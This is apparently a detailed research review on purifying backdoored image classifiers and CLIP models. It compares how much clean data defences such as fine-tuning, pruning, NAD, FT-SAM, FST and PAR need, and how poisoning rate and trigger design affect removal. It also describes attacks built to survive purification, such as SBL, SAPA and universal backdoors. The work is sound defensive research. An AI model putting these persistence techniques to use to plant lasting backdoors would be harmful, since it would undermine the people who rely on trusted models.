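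The three clean sets for CIFAR-10 contain 20, 100 and 1,000 images (2, 10 and 100 per class), all well below 5% of the training set. On Tiny ImageNet, the same numbers per class come to 0.4%, 2% and 20% of the training set.

Fine-tuning methods degraded most as the clean set shrank. FT-SAM, NAD and PBE, a method that trains on adversarial examples, lost much more accuracy and classified fewer triggered images correctly. SAU declined in the same way but less steeply. Dunnett and colleagues attribute the losses to overfitting, since these methods can adjust every weight in the network and do nothing to keep the weights from fitting a few images too closely.

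Most pruning methods changed less than fine-tuning did as the clean set shrank. Pruning leaves the remaining weights unchanged, so the clean images only influence which parts the defender removes. With too few images, the defender is more likely to remove the wrong parts. ANP's accuracy stayed steady, but its median attack success rate rose. A small clean set can therefore lead fine-tuning to damage the model and pruning to miss the backdoor.

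The study also gives reason to doubt the reported improvements of new methods over older ones. None of the newer pruning methods had a better median result than Fine-Pruning, which dates from 2018. Only FT-SAM and SAU removed the backdoor more effectively than vanilla fine-tuning, and both lost more accuracy. AWM, which its developers presented as an improvement on ANP for very small clean sets, did worse than ANP and left a high median ASR.

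### Why results for one method disagree

After vanilla fine-tuning with 5% clean data, the average ASR was 37.36% in Li and colleagues' 2021 paper and 6.29% in Xia and colleagues' 2022 paper. Both groups used the same small network, batches of 64 images, a starting learning rate of 0.1 and the same six types of attack. The table gives each attack's ASR before and after fine-tuning, in per cent, for both papers. Refool, one of the six attacks, overlays a second picture on the image so that it looks like a reflection in glass.

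| Attack | 2021, before | 2021, after | 2022, before | 2022, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 100.00 | 17.18 | 100.00 | 4.56 |
| Trojan | 100.00 | 71.76 | 99.81 | 3.57 |
| Blended | 99.97 | 36.60 | 79.42 | 3.08 |
| Label-Consistent | 99.21 | 75.08 | 45.94 | 11.42 |
| SIG | 99.91 | 9.18 | 99.98 | 9.12 |
| Refool | 95.16 | 14.38 | 100.00 | 5.96 |
| Average | 99.04 | 37.36 | 87.53 | 6.29 |

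Two of the attacks were weaker in the 2022 paper even before any defence was applied. Label-Consistent worked on fewer than half of the triggered images without a defence. Xia and colleagues give its poisoning rate as 20%. If the attack altered only airplanes, that can't be a share of the whole training set, because airplanes make up 10% of CIFAR-10. If they meant 20% of the airplanes, the attack altered only 2% of the training set, which might explain why it was weak.

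But attack strength explains only a small part of the gap. If fine-tuning had left the same proportion of each attack in 2022 as in 2021, the average would have been about 29.5%, nearly five times the 6.29% that Xia and colleagues measured. The Trojan attack began at almost 100% in both papers but ended at 71.76% in one and 3.57% in the other.

The amount of training is a more promising explanation. Li and colleagues fine-tuned the backdoored model until it converged, while Xia and colleagues fine-tuned theirs for ten epochs and then trained it for another ten. If the second round restarted at the high learning rate, it would have pushed the weights further from the backdoor. However, Li and colleagues found that repeated fine-tuning brought no further improvement on BadNets, which is some evidence against this explanation. They did not report the same test for Trojan or Label-Consistent,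 where the gap is largest.

Results also depend on when training stops. Li and colleagues measured NAD's performance against BadNets after each epoch. After one epoch, ASR was 1.36% but accuracy was only 47.25%. After two, accuracy had recovered to 77.91% and ASR had risen to 9.81%. By the fifth, accuracy was 81.55% and ASR was 4.21%. They also found that the student starts to imitate the teacher's remaining backdoor if it trains for too long, so they recommend stopping once accuracy on held-out clean images no longer improves.

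Data augmentation, the random alteration of images during training, can change the result even more. When Li and colleagues fine-tuned on a 5% clean set with their usual mixture of shifting, flipping and blanking out part of each image, the SIG attack's success rate fell to 9.18%. In a separate test with the same size of clean set, blanking out a smaller patch left it at 99.95%. For Refool, the smaller patch left a success rate of 91.86%, but blending pairs of training images left only 8.76%. Li and colleagues concluded that augmentation helps when the altered images happen to resemble the trigger.

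With 1% clean data, NAD lost less than five points of accuracy and left an ASR of 35.93% in the 2021 paper, but lost more than 17 points and left an ASR of 6.38% in the 2022 paper. These results seem to reflect a trade-off between reducing ASR and preserving accuracy. A setting called β controls how strongly the student must copy the teacher's attention, and raising it lowers both ASR and accuracy. Li and colleagues chose a different β for each attack.

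The widest gap is on the Blended attack. With 5% clean data and a 10% poisoning rate, Li and colleagues found that NAD cut the ASR to 4.04%. When Wei and colleagues ran NAD with BackdoorBench's default settings at the same two rates, the ASR was still 97.69%. Both experiments also used the same overlay strength, but the network and training settings differed, and Wei and colleagues did not adjust NAD for each attack. So 5% clean data was enough for NAD in only one of these two set-ups.

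### What a defender can check

Researchers use ASR to judge whether a clean set was large enough. They often use it to choose a method's settings too, which no defender can do. Examples include Li and colleagues' separate β for each attack and the narrow range for μ in the pruning method. Dunnett and colleagues add that even tuning for accuracy uses up clean images that could otherwise go into purification.

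Li and colleagues suggest choosing β as a defender would choose λ in D3, by setting a limit on accuracy loss. But a very small set can't even measure accuracy well. If a model is right with probability $p$, and the defender tests it on $n$ held-out images, the standard error of the measured accuracy is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

For a model with 90% accuracy, testing on 500 images gives a margin of error of about 2.6 percentage points at 95% confidence. With 50 images, the margin is about eight points. A defender who used all 50 clean images to measure accuracy, leaving none for purification, could still miss a five-point drop.

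Min and colleagues (2024) found that backdoors can return in purified models that had passed the ASR test. Their finding concerns purified models in general and doesn't identify a clean-set size that prevents this. The size tests described here measured only ASR and accuracy, so they can't show whether a backdoor is less likely to return in models purified with 2,500 images than in those purified with 50.

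## How do the poisoning rate and the trigger change the requirement?

A lower poisoning rate can make a backdoor harder to remove with vanilla fine-tuning, even when the amount of clean data stays the same. *Towards Stable Backdoor Purification through Feature Shift Tuning*, the 2023 paper by Min, Qin, Shen and Cheng that introduced FST, tested this on CIFAR-10 with 2% clean data, or 1,000 images. Vanilla fine-tuning removed the backdoor at poisoning rates of 10% and above, but at 1% it left an ASR of 99.83% for BadNets and 82.36% for Blended.

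A dirty-label attack with a 10% poisoning rate adds about 5,000 triggered images to the 5,000 real images of the target class, so half of the images with that label carry the trigger. At 1%, the attack adds 500 triggered images, and about one in eleven images with that label carries the trigger. At 0.5%, about one in twenty does.

### Separate and overlapping features

Most of an image classifier is a feature extractor, which turns an image into a list of numbers called features. The last layer then scores each class with a weighted sum of those features. The target class's score is $w_t \cdot z$, where $z$ is the list of features and $w_t$ is the last layer's weights for that class.

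Min and colleagues argue that at high poisoning rates, triggered images form their own cluster in feature space, separate from real images of the target class. The last layer has learned to give both clusters the same label. Because the clusters are separate, fine-tuning can change the weights so that the triggered cluster loses that label while the real one keeps it.

At low rates, they argue, the triggered images mix with real images of the target class. Suppose a triggered bird has features $z'$ and a real airplane has features $z$. The difference between their airplane scores is limited by

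$$|w_t\cdot z' - w_t\cdot z| \le \lVert w_t\rVert\,\lVert z'-z\rVert$$

When $z'$ and $z$ are nearly the same, a last layer with ordinary-sized weights gives them nearly the same score, so if it still recognises airplanes, it will also classify the triggered bird as one. The defender therefore has to change the features, but fine-tuning on images that the model already classifies correctly does little to change them.

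This account seems to conflict with the earlier toy classifier, in which clean data had no effect because the trigger shared nothing with ordinary images. Both can be true if a moderate overlap between the trigger and ordinary images is best for the defender. With too little overlap, clean data never changes the weights that the backdoor uses, and with too much, the last layer can't separate triggered images from real ones.

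### Tests of the account

Min and colleagues tested the idea by forcing the features to change. In FE-tuning, the defender gives the last layer new random weights, freezes them and trains only the feature extractor. The random layer doesn't map the old features to the right labels, so the extractor has to learn new features that suit it. In FT-init, the defender also starts with a random last layer but trains the whole network.

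FE-tuning and FT-init both removed more of the backdoor than vanilla fine-tuning at poisoning rates of 1% and 0.5%. FE-tuning removed more than FT-init but lost more accuracy, as the account predicts. FE-tuning freezes the last layer, so training can only change the extractor's features, whereas FT-init lets the last layer adapt to the old features.

But a random last layer also makes the model fit the clean images poorly. According to Zhu and colleagues, vanilla fine-tuning is held back because the model already fits those images well. The larger gradients from a poor fit would therefore help even if the features had never been mixed. FE-tuning's advantage over FT-init is harder to explain this way, because both start with the same high loss. Good fit alone also doesn't explain why the poisoning rate should matter, because backdoored models fit clean images well at high poisoning rates too.

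The other evidence is a set of plots that Min and colleagues made for models poisoned with Blended, using t-SNE to reduce each image's features to a point on a flat map. At a 10% poisoning rate the triggered images formed a separate group, and at a low rate they mixed with the target class. t-SNE is designed to keep near neighbours together but distorts larger distances, so groups that overlap on the map may still be separable in the full feature space. A more direct test would be to train a linear classifier on all the features to tell triggered images from real target-class images.

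The pattern may not hold for other models. *Logit-Margin Repulsion for Backdoor Defense* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) shows t-SNE plots of a backdoored model in which triggered images lay close to the target class and drifted across several clusters. The default poisoning rate was 10%, at which Min and colleagues had seen a separate group. *Efficient Backdoor Attacks for Deep Neural Networks in Real-world Scenarios* (2023), a study of attackers who can reach only part of the training data, also found that clean and poisoned features were entangled. It supports a difference between triggers, because the entanglement was stronger for Blended, whose trigger has features closer to those of ordinary images.

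### Feature shift tuning

FST is a compromise between FE-tuning and FT-init. It trains the whole network from a random last layer but keeps that layer from returning to its old weights:

$$\min_{\theta,\,w}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in D_{cl}}\big[\ell(f_{\theta,w}(x),y)\big] + \alpha\,\langle w, w^{ori}\rangle \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert w\rVert = C$$

$\theta$ stands for the weights of the feature extractor, $w$ for those of the last layer, $w^{ori}$ for the last layer's original weights and $C$ for a constant. The first term preserves accuracy on the clean set $D_{cl}$. The inner product in the second term equals $\lVert w\rVert\,\lVert w^{ori}\rVert\cos\phi$, where $\phi$ is the angle between the new and old weights. Both lengths are fixed, so the penalty can fall only if $\phi$ increases. Without the constraint, the optimiser could reduce the penalty indefinitely by making $w$ longer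 in the direction opposite to $w^{ori}$.

A low poisoning rate doesn't always mean that the defender needs a larger clean set. With 2% clean data on CIFAR-10, FST left an average ASR of 0.52% across the attacks in the main comparison. On VGG19-BN, an older type of image network, the average was 6.18%. Min and colleagues also found that FST kept ASR low with as few as 50 clean images, while 1,000 were too few for vanilla fine-tuning at the same low poisoning rate.

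FST's success doesn't prove that mixed features caused the problem, because a method with a different aim uses almost the same procedure. FST was designed to shift features, while D3 moves a model away from its starting weights to leave the backdoor region. Wei, Liu and Zha, who developed D3, point out that FST is a special case of it. If the loss limit $\epsilon$ is zero and the distance is $d = -\langle w, w^{ori}\rangle$, D3 minimises $\langle w, w^{ori}\rangle + \lambda L_{cl}$, which is FST's objective multiplied by $\lambda$, with $\alpha = 1/\lambda$.

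### Later tests of the poisoning rate

*Circumventing Backdoor Space via Weight Symmetry* (Peng, Yang and colleagues, 2025) provides the most useful later comparison because it tests several methods on the same attacks at two poisoning rates. It also introduces TSC, a method that builds on mode connectivity repair. TSC copies the backdoored model and reorders the copy's neurons, so that the copy behaves identically but has very different weights. It then trains a curve between the two models on clean data and takes a model from partway along it, where the backdoor should be weaker. A second curve restores accuracy.

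The defender had 5% clean data on CIFAR-10. Each cell gives the ASR (%) at a 5% poisoning rate and then at 1%.

| Attack | No defence | ANP | FT-SAM | I-BAU | SAU | TSC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 88.74 / 74.73 | 0.02 / 0.04 | 3.50 / 1.57 | 0.92 / 2.29 | 1.74 / 2.06 | 1.90 / 1.26 |
| Blended | 99.61 / 94.88 | 18.76 / 60.52 | 29.59 / 49.36 | 34.86 / 25.74 | 7.74 / 36.16 | 10.53 / 12.46 |
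| LF | 98.03 / 86.44 | 2.46 / 11.28 | 7.44 / 11.71 | 45.66 / 69.28 | 1.71 / 18.12 | 3.78 / 11.67 |
| SSBA | 94.91 / 73.44 | 0.13 / 0.31 | 2.87 / 1.49 | 1.54 / 4.87 | 2.06 / 0.99 | 2.18 / 2.18 |
| Label-Consistent | 98.33 / 75.93 | 13.83 / 31.46 | 57.18 / 39.40 | 1.99 / 0.71 | 1.50 / 3.77 | 2.38 / 5.78 |

The low-rate effect is clear for LF and Blended, whose triggers cover the whole image. All five methods left a higher ASR for LF at 1% poisoning than at 5%, although the attack was weaker at 1% before purification. Four of the five also did so for Blended. For BadNets and SSBA, every method left an ASR below 5% at both poisoning rates, and the differences are too small to mean much. SAU removed BadNets at the 1% rate but cut clean accuracy from 93.14% to 65.38%, a loss that ASR doesn't measure.

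Even for Blended, the effect didn't carry over to ImageNet100, a set of 100 ImageNet classes. FT-SAM failed at both poisoning rates, but it left a lower ASR at 0.5% (75.43%) than at 1% (82.00%).

Zhu and colleagues report a smaller effect in the supplement to their FT-SAM paper, again with 5% clean data on CIFAR-10. FT-SAM's average ASR over ten attacks was 2.47% at a 10% poisoning rate, 3.91% at 5% and 3.21% at 1%, but they retuned the defence for the two lower rates by adjusting the size of the weight perturbation. I-BAU's average rose from 11.18% at the 5% rate to 19.89% at 1%, but the change varied by attack. Its ASR rose from 28.73% to 72.01% on LF and fell from 40.60% to 11.01% on Label-Consistent.

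In these tests, Fine-Pruning, NAD and ANP left almost the same average ASR at the 5% and 1% poisoning rates. But the undefended average was 92.63% at 5% and only 75.59% at 1%, so the defenses removed a smaller share of it at 1%. NAD left about 60% of the undefended average at 5% and 72% at 1%. The supplement prints identical results for vanilla fine-tuning at both rates, so it doesn't show how the rate affects that method. For Blended at 1%, the printed ASR is ten points higher after fine-tuning than before.

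Other evidence, from BadNets, goes against the idea that backdoors are generally harder to remove at low poisoning rates. Wei, Liu and Zha tested rates of 1%, 30% and 50%. After FT-SAM, the attack success rate was 1.57%, 1.81% and 3.17%, respectively, and after their own method it was 0.68%, 0.99% and 1.51%. After ANP, it was highest at the 30% poisoning rate, at 27.48%, compared with 9.61% at the 1% rate.

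The BadNets model that Min and colleagues could not repair at a 1% poisoning rate may have had an unusually strong backdoor. Its ASR was still 99.83% after fine-tuning. At the same rate, the BadNets models of Peng's and Zhu's groups had an ASR of only about 74% before any defence, and both groups reduced it to less than 2.5% with Fine-Pruning, which includes fine-tuning. The three groups evidently tested different attacks, even though they used the same name and poisoning rate.

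Vanilla fine-tuning can also fail when the poisoning rate is high. In CIFAR-10 tests at a 10% rate by Zhu's group and by Wei, Liu and Zha, Blended still had an ASR above 80% after fine-tuning. Both teams used more clean data than Min and colleagues. On the GTSRB traffic signs, Wei, Liu and Zha found that the ASR after fine-tuning was 100% for Blended and 99.1% for SSBA.

In *SoK*, the largest survey of the subject, Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) ran more than 3,000 experiments and concluded, contrary to Min and colleagues, that defences become less robust as the poisoning rate rises. Much of that trend comes from defences that barely work. If a defence leaves most of the poison in place, its ASR will rise as the attack gets stronger. For example, Spectral Signatures, which tries to filter poisoned images out of the training set, had an average ASR on CIFAR-100 of 41.4% at a 0.5% poisoning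 rate and 95.3% at 20%.

Abad and colleagues' averages for purification fit the low-rate effect a little better. NAD left an average ASR of 32.0% at a 0.5% poisoning rate, 33.2% at 1%, 20.5% at 5% and 25.0% at 20%, while I-BAU stayed between 24.6% and 26.2%. These figures combine several attacks and network types. When they repeated one BadNets experiment ten times at a 0.5% rate, ASR varied widely for more than half of the defences, so a difference of a few points between single runs at low rates is weak evidence.

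*Self-Purification Mitigates Backdoors in Multimodal Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports that, in models that generate text from images and prompts, ASR generally increased as the poisoning rate rose from 10% to 50%, both without a defence and with the existing defences it tested. Those rates are all at or above the level at which Min and colleagues found fine-tuning effective, so the result doesn't test their claim about 1%.

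Zhu's and Peng's groups held the clean set at 5% while they varied the poisoning rate. Their results show which methods still work at low rates, but not how many more clean images would make a failing method work. If the features really are mixed, more clean images may not help vanilla fine-tuning much, since the model already classifies such images correctly.

### Triggers at the same rate

The choice of trigger often matters more than a fivefold change in the poisoning rate. The results below, from Zhu and colleagues' supplement, are ASRs in per cent on CIFAR-10 at a 1% poisoning rate with 5% clean data.

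| Attack | No defence | Fine-Pruning | NAD | ANP | I-BAU | FT-SAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WaNet | 81.05 | 0.49 | 2.59 | 1.24 | 1.19 | 0.76 |
| BadNets | 74.20 | 2.44 | 10.87 | 5.84 | 2.80 | 1.31 |
| SSBA | 70.69 | 7.20 | 54.54 | 24.48 | 1.10 | 1.81 |
| Blended | 73.88 | 5.97 | 47.94 | 49.33 | 7.26 | 4.62 |
| Label-Consistent | 94.41 | 30.77 | 87.73 | 93.83 | 11.01 | 4.97 |
| SIG | 78.68 | 67.74 | 78.11 | 78.38 | 31.69 | 3.29 |
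| LF | 85.94 | 61.76 | 77.48 | 45.53 | 72.01 | 4.50 |
| Trojan | 99.89 | 98.32 | 99.87 | 99.86 | 59.07 | 8.23 |

Every method removed WaNet, but only FT-SAM brought Trojan below 50%. Min and colleagues also found that almost every method removed WaNet. How easily people can see a trigger is a poor guide to how hard it is to remove, since WaNet's warping is much harder to see than Blended's overlay.

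WaNet may be weak partly because of how researchers train these models. Xu and colleagues found that BackdoorBench's WaNet models were undertrained, and other WaNet models may be too. In Yang and colleagues' tests, the WaNet model began with a clean accuracy of 93.10%, about three points below most of the other models, and NAD raised it to 95.46%. An undertrained model can still learn from clean images, so its gradients are larger and fine-tuning changes it more.

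The strength of the overlay affects how hard Blended is to defend against. Zhu and colleagues overlaid the second picture at a strength of 0.1, while Min and colleagues used 0.2, which Wei, Liu and Zha describe as particularly hard to defend against. Overlay strength may explain why FT-SAM left an ASR of only 4.62% for Blended in the table above but 49.36% in the tests by Peng and colleagues, whose undefended model had a much higher ASR at the same poisoning rate.

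Results for the Label-Consistent attack vary even more. At a 0.5% poisoning rate, Min and colleagues measured an attack success rate (ASR) of 98.17% after ANP, 81.94% after I-BAU and 1.71% after FST. At 1%, Peng and colleagues found that I-BAU reduced the ASR of the same type of attack to 0.71%. The average printed for I-BAU in the FST paper is also unreliable, because it is given as 54.46% while the individual results average about 21.3%.

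Yang and colleagues compared triggers at a 10% poisoning rate with 1% clean data. The hardest to remove was DFST, which changes the style of the whole image and trains the network to rely on complex features instead of simple ones. Fine-Pruning left DFST's ASR at 100%, NAD at 91.73% and I-BAU at 24.16%. All three left WaNet's ASR at 3% or less. The paper's own method, LMR, reduced DFST's ASR to 0.70%. It identifies the likely target class, then trains the model to give that class a lower score on clean images from the other classes. In a separate test on BadNets and LIRA, an attack with an invisible trigger, LMR reduced ASR to about 0.5% with only ten clean images.

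### Attacks that were weak to begin with

A low ASR after purification is weak evidence that purification worked if the attack rarely succeeded beforehand. In Min and colleagues' tests, SSBA at a 0.5% rate was already weak without any defence, so its low final ASR doesn't show that it is easier to remove than Label-Consistent. At a 1% rate, the final ASRs after NAD look similar, at 54.54% for SSBA and 47.94% for Blended, but NAD left 77% of SSBA's original ASR and 65% of Blended's.

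Clean-label attacks are especially likely to fail at low poisoning rates. *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026) measures their poisoning rate as a share of the target class. At 10%, SIG reached an ASR of 48.18% and Label-Consistent only 1.78%, so the main tests used 50%. With ten equal classes, 10% of one class is 1% of the training set. Zhu and colleagues measured an ASR of 94.41% for Label-Consistent at that overall rate, which again suggests that versions of the attack differ greatly.

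On ImageNet100, Peng and colleagues measured an ASR of 0.61% for Label-Consistent at a 0.5% poisoning rate with no defence. Every defence they tried kept it below 1%, but there was no working backdoor to remove. At a 1% poisoning rate, the ASR was 32.97% without a defence, and mode connectivity repair raised it to 76.75%. A weak backdoor can therefore become stronger during purification, even though the defender trains only on clean images.

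An attack may also fail entirely if the poisoning rate is too low. *Test-Time Attention Purification for Backdoored Large Vision Language Models* (2026) found this in a model that answers questions about pictures. At a 10% poisoning rate, the attack success rate was 98.8% for BadNets and 92.6% for Blended. At 0.1%, it was zero for both.

### Attacks designed for low rates

Some attackers can avoid this loss of strength or deliberately make the features of triggered and clean images overlap. Adaptive-Blend and Adaptive-Patch use few poisoned images and add others that carry the trigger but keep their correct labels. The network therefore can't rely on the trigger alone, which draws the features of triggered images closer to those of clean ones. In the Bypass attack, the attacker controls training and penalises the network for any difference between the two.

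Min and colleagues tested FST against all three attacks, and it still purified the models. Wei, Liu and Zha later tested D3 on Adaptive-Blend, where it reduced ASR from 67.11% to 1.24% at a 1% poisoning rate and from 95.18% to 0.83% at 10%. These attacks target defences that look for separate features, whereas FST and D3 push the model away from its old weights whether or not the features are separate.

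Other attacks make the backdoor harder to remove. SBL trains the model in stages so that later fine-tuning on clean data has little effect on the backdoor. When Peng and colleagues used SBL to plant a BadNets trigger, the ASR after FT-SAM was 60.03% at a 5% poisoning rate and 59.58% at 1%. For ordinary BadNets, it was below 4% at both rates.

SAPA achieves something similar by poisoning data alone. It optimises the poisoned images so that the backdoor still works after small changes to the trained weights. With 250 poisoned images in CIFAR-10, a 0.5% rate, it had an attack success rate (ASR) of 84.80%. Even when the defender had 2,500 clean images, ten for every poisoned one, Fine-Pruning, ANP and FT-SAM each left the ASR above 81%. Narcissus, a clean-label attack whose trigger is optimised to resemble the target class, had an ASR of 80.58% at the same poisoning rate, but FT-SAM reduced it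 to 14.08%.

SAU cut SAPA's ASR to 0.68% with the same 2,500 images, and Neural Cleanse cut it to 1.52%. Both methods search for input changes that act like the trigger and then train the model to ignore them, so they may be less affected by a backdoor's resistance to small weight changes. But Neural Cleanse repairs a model only if it first detects a backdoor, and it left the Blended model with a 1% poisoning rate unchanged, at an ASR of 94.88%.

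## Does the requirement hold for larger datasets and other kinds of model?

The usual clean set for CIFAR-10 is 5% of the training data, which is 2,500 images, or 250 per class. How many images a defender needs for ImageNet-1K, which has 1,000 classes, depends on which of these figures stays the same. If it is the percentage, the defender needs about 64,000 images. If it is the total, 2,500 images are enough, which is fewer than three per class. If it is the number per class, the defender needs 250,000 images, almost 20% of the training set.

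The clean set is used both to find the trigger and to preserve accuracy, and the number of images needed for each may also grow at different rates. Finding the trigger might take no more images on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10, but preserving accuracy should take more, because ImageNet has 100 times as many classes.

### A backdoor with 1,000 targets

*Universal Backdoor Attacks* (Schneider, Lukas and Kerschbaum, 2023) measured a requirement larger than all three estimates. Its backdoor gives every ImageNet-1K class its own trigger, so the attacker can choose any target class when using the model. The trigger is a small grid of 30 black and white squares in the corner of the image, and each square stands for a visual feature that an ordinary classifier uses to tell classes apart. Similar classes therefore have similar grids, and learning one trigger helps the network learn the others. With 2,000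 poisoned images, or two per class, ASR averaged 80.1% over the 1,000 targets.

Each defence received 1% of the clean data, about 12,800 images or 13 per class, and was stopped if it lowered clean accuracy by more than two points. The table gives the average attack success rate (ASR) in per cent.

| Defence | 2,000 poisoned images (0.16%) | 5,000 (0.39%) | 8,000 (0.62%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.1 | 95.5 | 95.7 |
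| Vanilla fine-tuning | 70.3 | 94.5 | 95.5 |
| Fine-Pruning | 73.5 | 95.2 | 95.6 |
| Neural Cleanse | 70.1 | 95.1 | 95.4 |
| NAD | 73.9 | 94.6 | 95.3 |

They then measured how much clean data fine-tuning needed to remove the backdoor completely within the same accuracy limit. Even the weakest version, with 2,000 poisoned images, required about 40% of the clean data, or 512,466 images. That is about 200 times the fixed-number estimate, eight times the fraction estimate and twice the per-class estimate. The per-class estimate is the closest, but one experiment with an unusual attack isn't enough to establish a rule.

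A defender with half a million trusted images could train a new model on them. Requiring even a small fraction of the training data to be trusted becomes impractical as datasets grow. Schneider and colleagues also attacked a model trained on 7.8 million images, and 1% of that set is 78,000 images, more than all of CIFAR-100.

### Why the figure is so high

The number of targets explains why Neural Cleanse failed. It looks for one class that stands out, and none does when all 1,000 classes have a trigger. Fine-tuning and NAD don't look for a target, so their failure needs another explanation. Similarity between the grids isn't the cause, because the defences also failed against an attack that gave each class an unrelated random grid. With 8,000 poisoned images, that attack had an ASR of 100%, and no defence reduced it by more than two points. But both attacks had 1,000 targets, so the comparison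 doesn't show whether a backdoor with one target would have been easier to remove.

Earlier work suggests that the dataset matters too. The defence settings came from *Pick Your Poison* (2023), in which Lukas and Kerschbaum tuned them to remove a BadNets backdoor from ImageNet-1K models. Schneider and colleagues report that the study also found backdoored ImageNet-1K models robust against defences.

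Those settings were gentle by the standards of CIFAR-10 experiments. Fine-tuning ran for 5,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.0005, whereas Li and colleagues started at 0.1 on CIFAR-10. The sum of the learning rate over all steps limits how far the weights can move. This sum is 2.5 for the ImageNet models and up to 40 for 400 steps at Li and colleagues' starting rate. The comparison is rough because the networks and their gradients differ, but the ImageNet models may have stayed close to their backdoored weights. Schneider and colleagues tried other settings for fine-tuning and Fine-Pruning and found no significant improvement. They doubled the learning rate for the 40% experiment, so the amount of data was not the only change.

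The accuracy limit was also strict. On CIFAR-10, SAU lost about six points of accuracy with 500 images, which would have broken a two-point limit. On ImageNet, Schneider and colleagues found that ASR fell linearly as they allowed fine-tuning to lose more accuracy. To stay within the limit, they cut the pruning rate in Fine-Pruning from 10% to 0.1%. The layer they pruned has 512 filters, so 0.1% is about half a filter, and Fine-Pruning was hardly different from fine-tuning.

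These causes probably reinforce each other. Thirteen images per class are a poor sample of what the model has learned, so accuracy drops early, and the limit then stops the defence before the weights have moved far. The half-million figure applies to one gentle form of fine-tuning under a strict limit. The four defences tested did not include methods such as SAU and FT-SAM, which did much better than fine-tuning on CIFAR-10.

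### More poison, harder removal

Poisoning more images made this backdoor harder to remove. Fine-tuning cut ASR by 9.8 points when the attacker had poisoned 2,000 images, but by only 0.2 points when the attacker had poisoned 8,000. Min and colleagues had found the opposite on CIFAR-10, where fine-tuning failed at low poisoning rates and succeeded at high ones.

The CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-1K experiments cover different ranges of poisoning. At the 10% rate on CIFAR-10, about half of the images with the target label carry the trigger. In ImageNet-1K, even 8,000 poisoned images amount to eight per class, among almost 1,300 real ones. None of the ImageNet models came near the range in which fine-tuning should become easier.

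With 2,000 poisoned images, the network had also only partly learned the backdoor. The trigger worked at least 98% of the time for half of the classes but never for some others. Adding more poisoned images let the network learn the backdoor fully, whereas the CIFAR-10 backdoors in Min and colleagues' comparison already worked well at the low poisoning rate. If both results are right, fine-tuning has the most trouble removing a backdoor when there is just enough poison for the network to learn it fully.

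### Image–text models

Requiring a fixed fraction of the training data makes little sense for CLIP, which matches images with captions. OpenAI trained it on 400 million image–caption pairs, so 5% would be 20 million. In *Perturb and Recover*, Singh, Croce and Hein (2024) used 250,000 clean pairs, or about 0.06%, which they describe as similar to the amount used in earlier work on CleanCLIP.

That percentage is misleading because the backdoor was added after the model had been trained on the 400 million pairs. To save computing time, the researchers took OpenAI's finished model and trained it further on 400,000 pairs, of which 2,000 were poisoned. The clean set was 62.5% as large as this second dataset. A backdoor learned during the original training might be harder to remove. Singh and colleagues purified one model poisoned from the start of its training, reducing ASR from 91.3% to zero,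 but that model classified only 5.9% of ordinary ImageNet images correctly.

Their method, PAR, resembles D3 but measures distance in the model's outputs instead of its weights. CLIP turns each image into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and does the same for each caption. For a batch $B$ of clean images, PAR computes

$$S = \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{x\in B}\lVert \phi(x)-\phi_P(x)\rVert^2$$

where $\phi_P(x)$ is the poisoned model's embedding of image $x$ and $\phi(x)$ is the current model's. It does the same for captions. Training increases both distances until they pass a threshold $\tau$, while CLIP's ordinary loss keeps matching images and captions together.

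Singh and colleagues varied the number of clean pairs for two attacks, one with a small striped patch and one with faint stripes over the whole image. Each cell gives clean accuracy on ImageNet, then ASR, both in per cent.

| Clean pairs | Striped patch (BadNets) | Striped overlay (Blended) |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 57.6 / 99.8 | 57.6 / 95.6 |
| 50,000 | 48.4 / 76.8 | 48.4 / 13.4 |
| 100,000 | 48.8 / 56.0 | 48.1 / 0.5 |
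| 250,000 | 53.0 / 42.4 | 53.5 / 0.1 |

For the overlay, 100,000 pairs removed the backdoor as effectively as 250,000 did, but accuracy was more than five points lower. This matches the CIFAR-10 pattern, in which shrinking the clean set lowers accuracy before it prevents removal. For the patch, even 250,000 pairs left an ASR of 42.4%. Singh and colleagues consider PAR effective against the patch with 100,000 pairs, but that is a generous assessment because the ASR was 56%. Training time may explain part of the effect of dataset size. If every run used ten epochs and batches of 2,048, the model received about 240 weight updates with the smallest set and about 1,220 with the largest.

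The trigger's design mattered at least as much as the number of pairs. With 250,000 pairs, CleanCLIP left an ASR of 14.5% for a random-noise patch and 62.3% for the striped patch. CleanCLIP trains on heavily distorted copies of the clean images, and Singh and colleagues suspect that the distortions include something like random noise but nothing like stripes. When they added stripes to the distortions, the ASR of the striped overlay fell from 61.8% to 0.1%, but a real defender wouldn't know to add them.

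Training settings had a large effect too. With the same 250,000 pairs, raising CleanCLIP's learning rate by 50% lowered the striped patch's ASR from 62.3% to 16.8% and accuracy from 53.0% to 49.8%.

### Using fewer images to find the trigger

*InverTune* (Sun, Li and colleagues, NDSS security conference, 2026) presented a defence for CLIP that uses a tenth as much clean data as its competitors. It first looks for a single change to the pixels that makes the model misclassify as many images as possible. In a backdoored model, the resulting errors are concentrated on the attacker's target. When the target was "mushroom", the share of images that the model labelled as mushrooms rose by 97 percentage points. The method then reconstructs a trigger for that target, finds the neurons that respond to the trigger and retrains only those.

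The results below are for BadCLIP, an attack designed for CLIP, with accuracy measured on ImageNet. CleanerCLIP is a later variant of CleanCLIP.

| Defence | Clean data | Clean accuracy (%) | ASR (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 58.32 | 98.36 |
| Vanilla fine-tuning | 500,000 pairs | 54.16 | 86.03 |
| CleanCLIP | 500,000 pairs | 54.18 | 75.17 |
| CleanerCLIP | 500,000 pairs | 51.74 | 21.16 |
| PAR | 500,000 pairs | 50.95 | 17.78 |
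| InverTune | 50,000 images | 55.25 | 0.49 |

InverTune's images came from ImageNet, which could have helped it on an ImageNet test, but it also kept the highest accuracy at finding captions for photographs from another collection. Sun and colleagues did not run the other defences with 50,000 samples or vary the size of their own set. Their result therefore shows that 50,000 images can be enough for InverTune, but not that 50,000 is the minimum or that the other defences need ten times as many.

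The final retraining step used only 64 images, which was enough because the earlier steps had already identified the target and a working trigger. When the researchers deliberately supplied the wrong target, "bee", the attack success rate (ASR) stayed at 78.88%.

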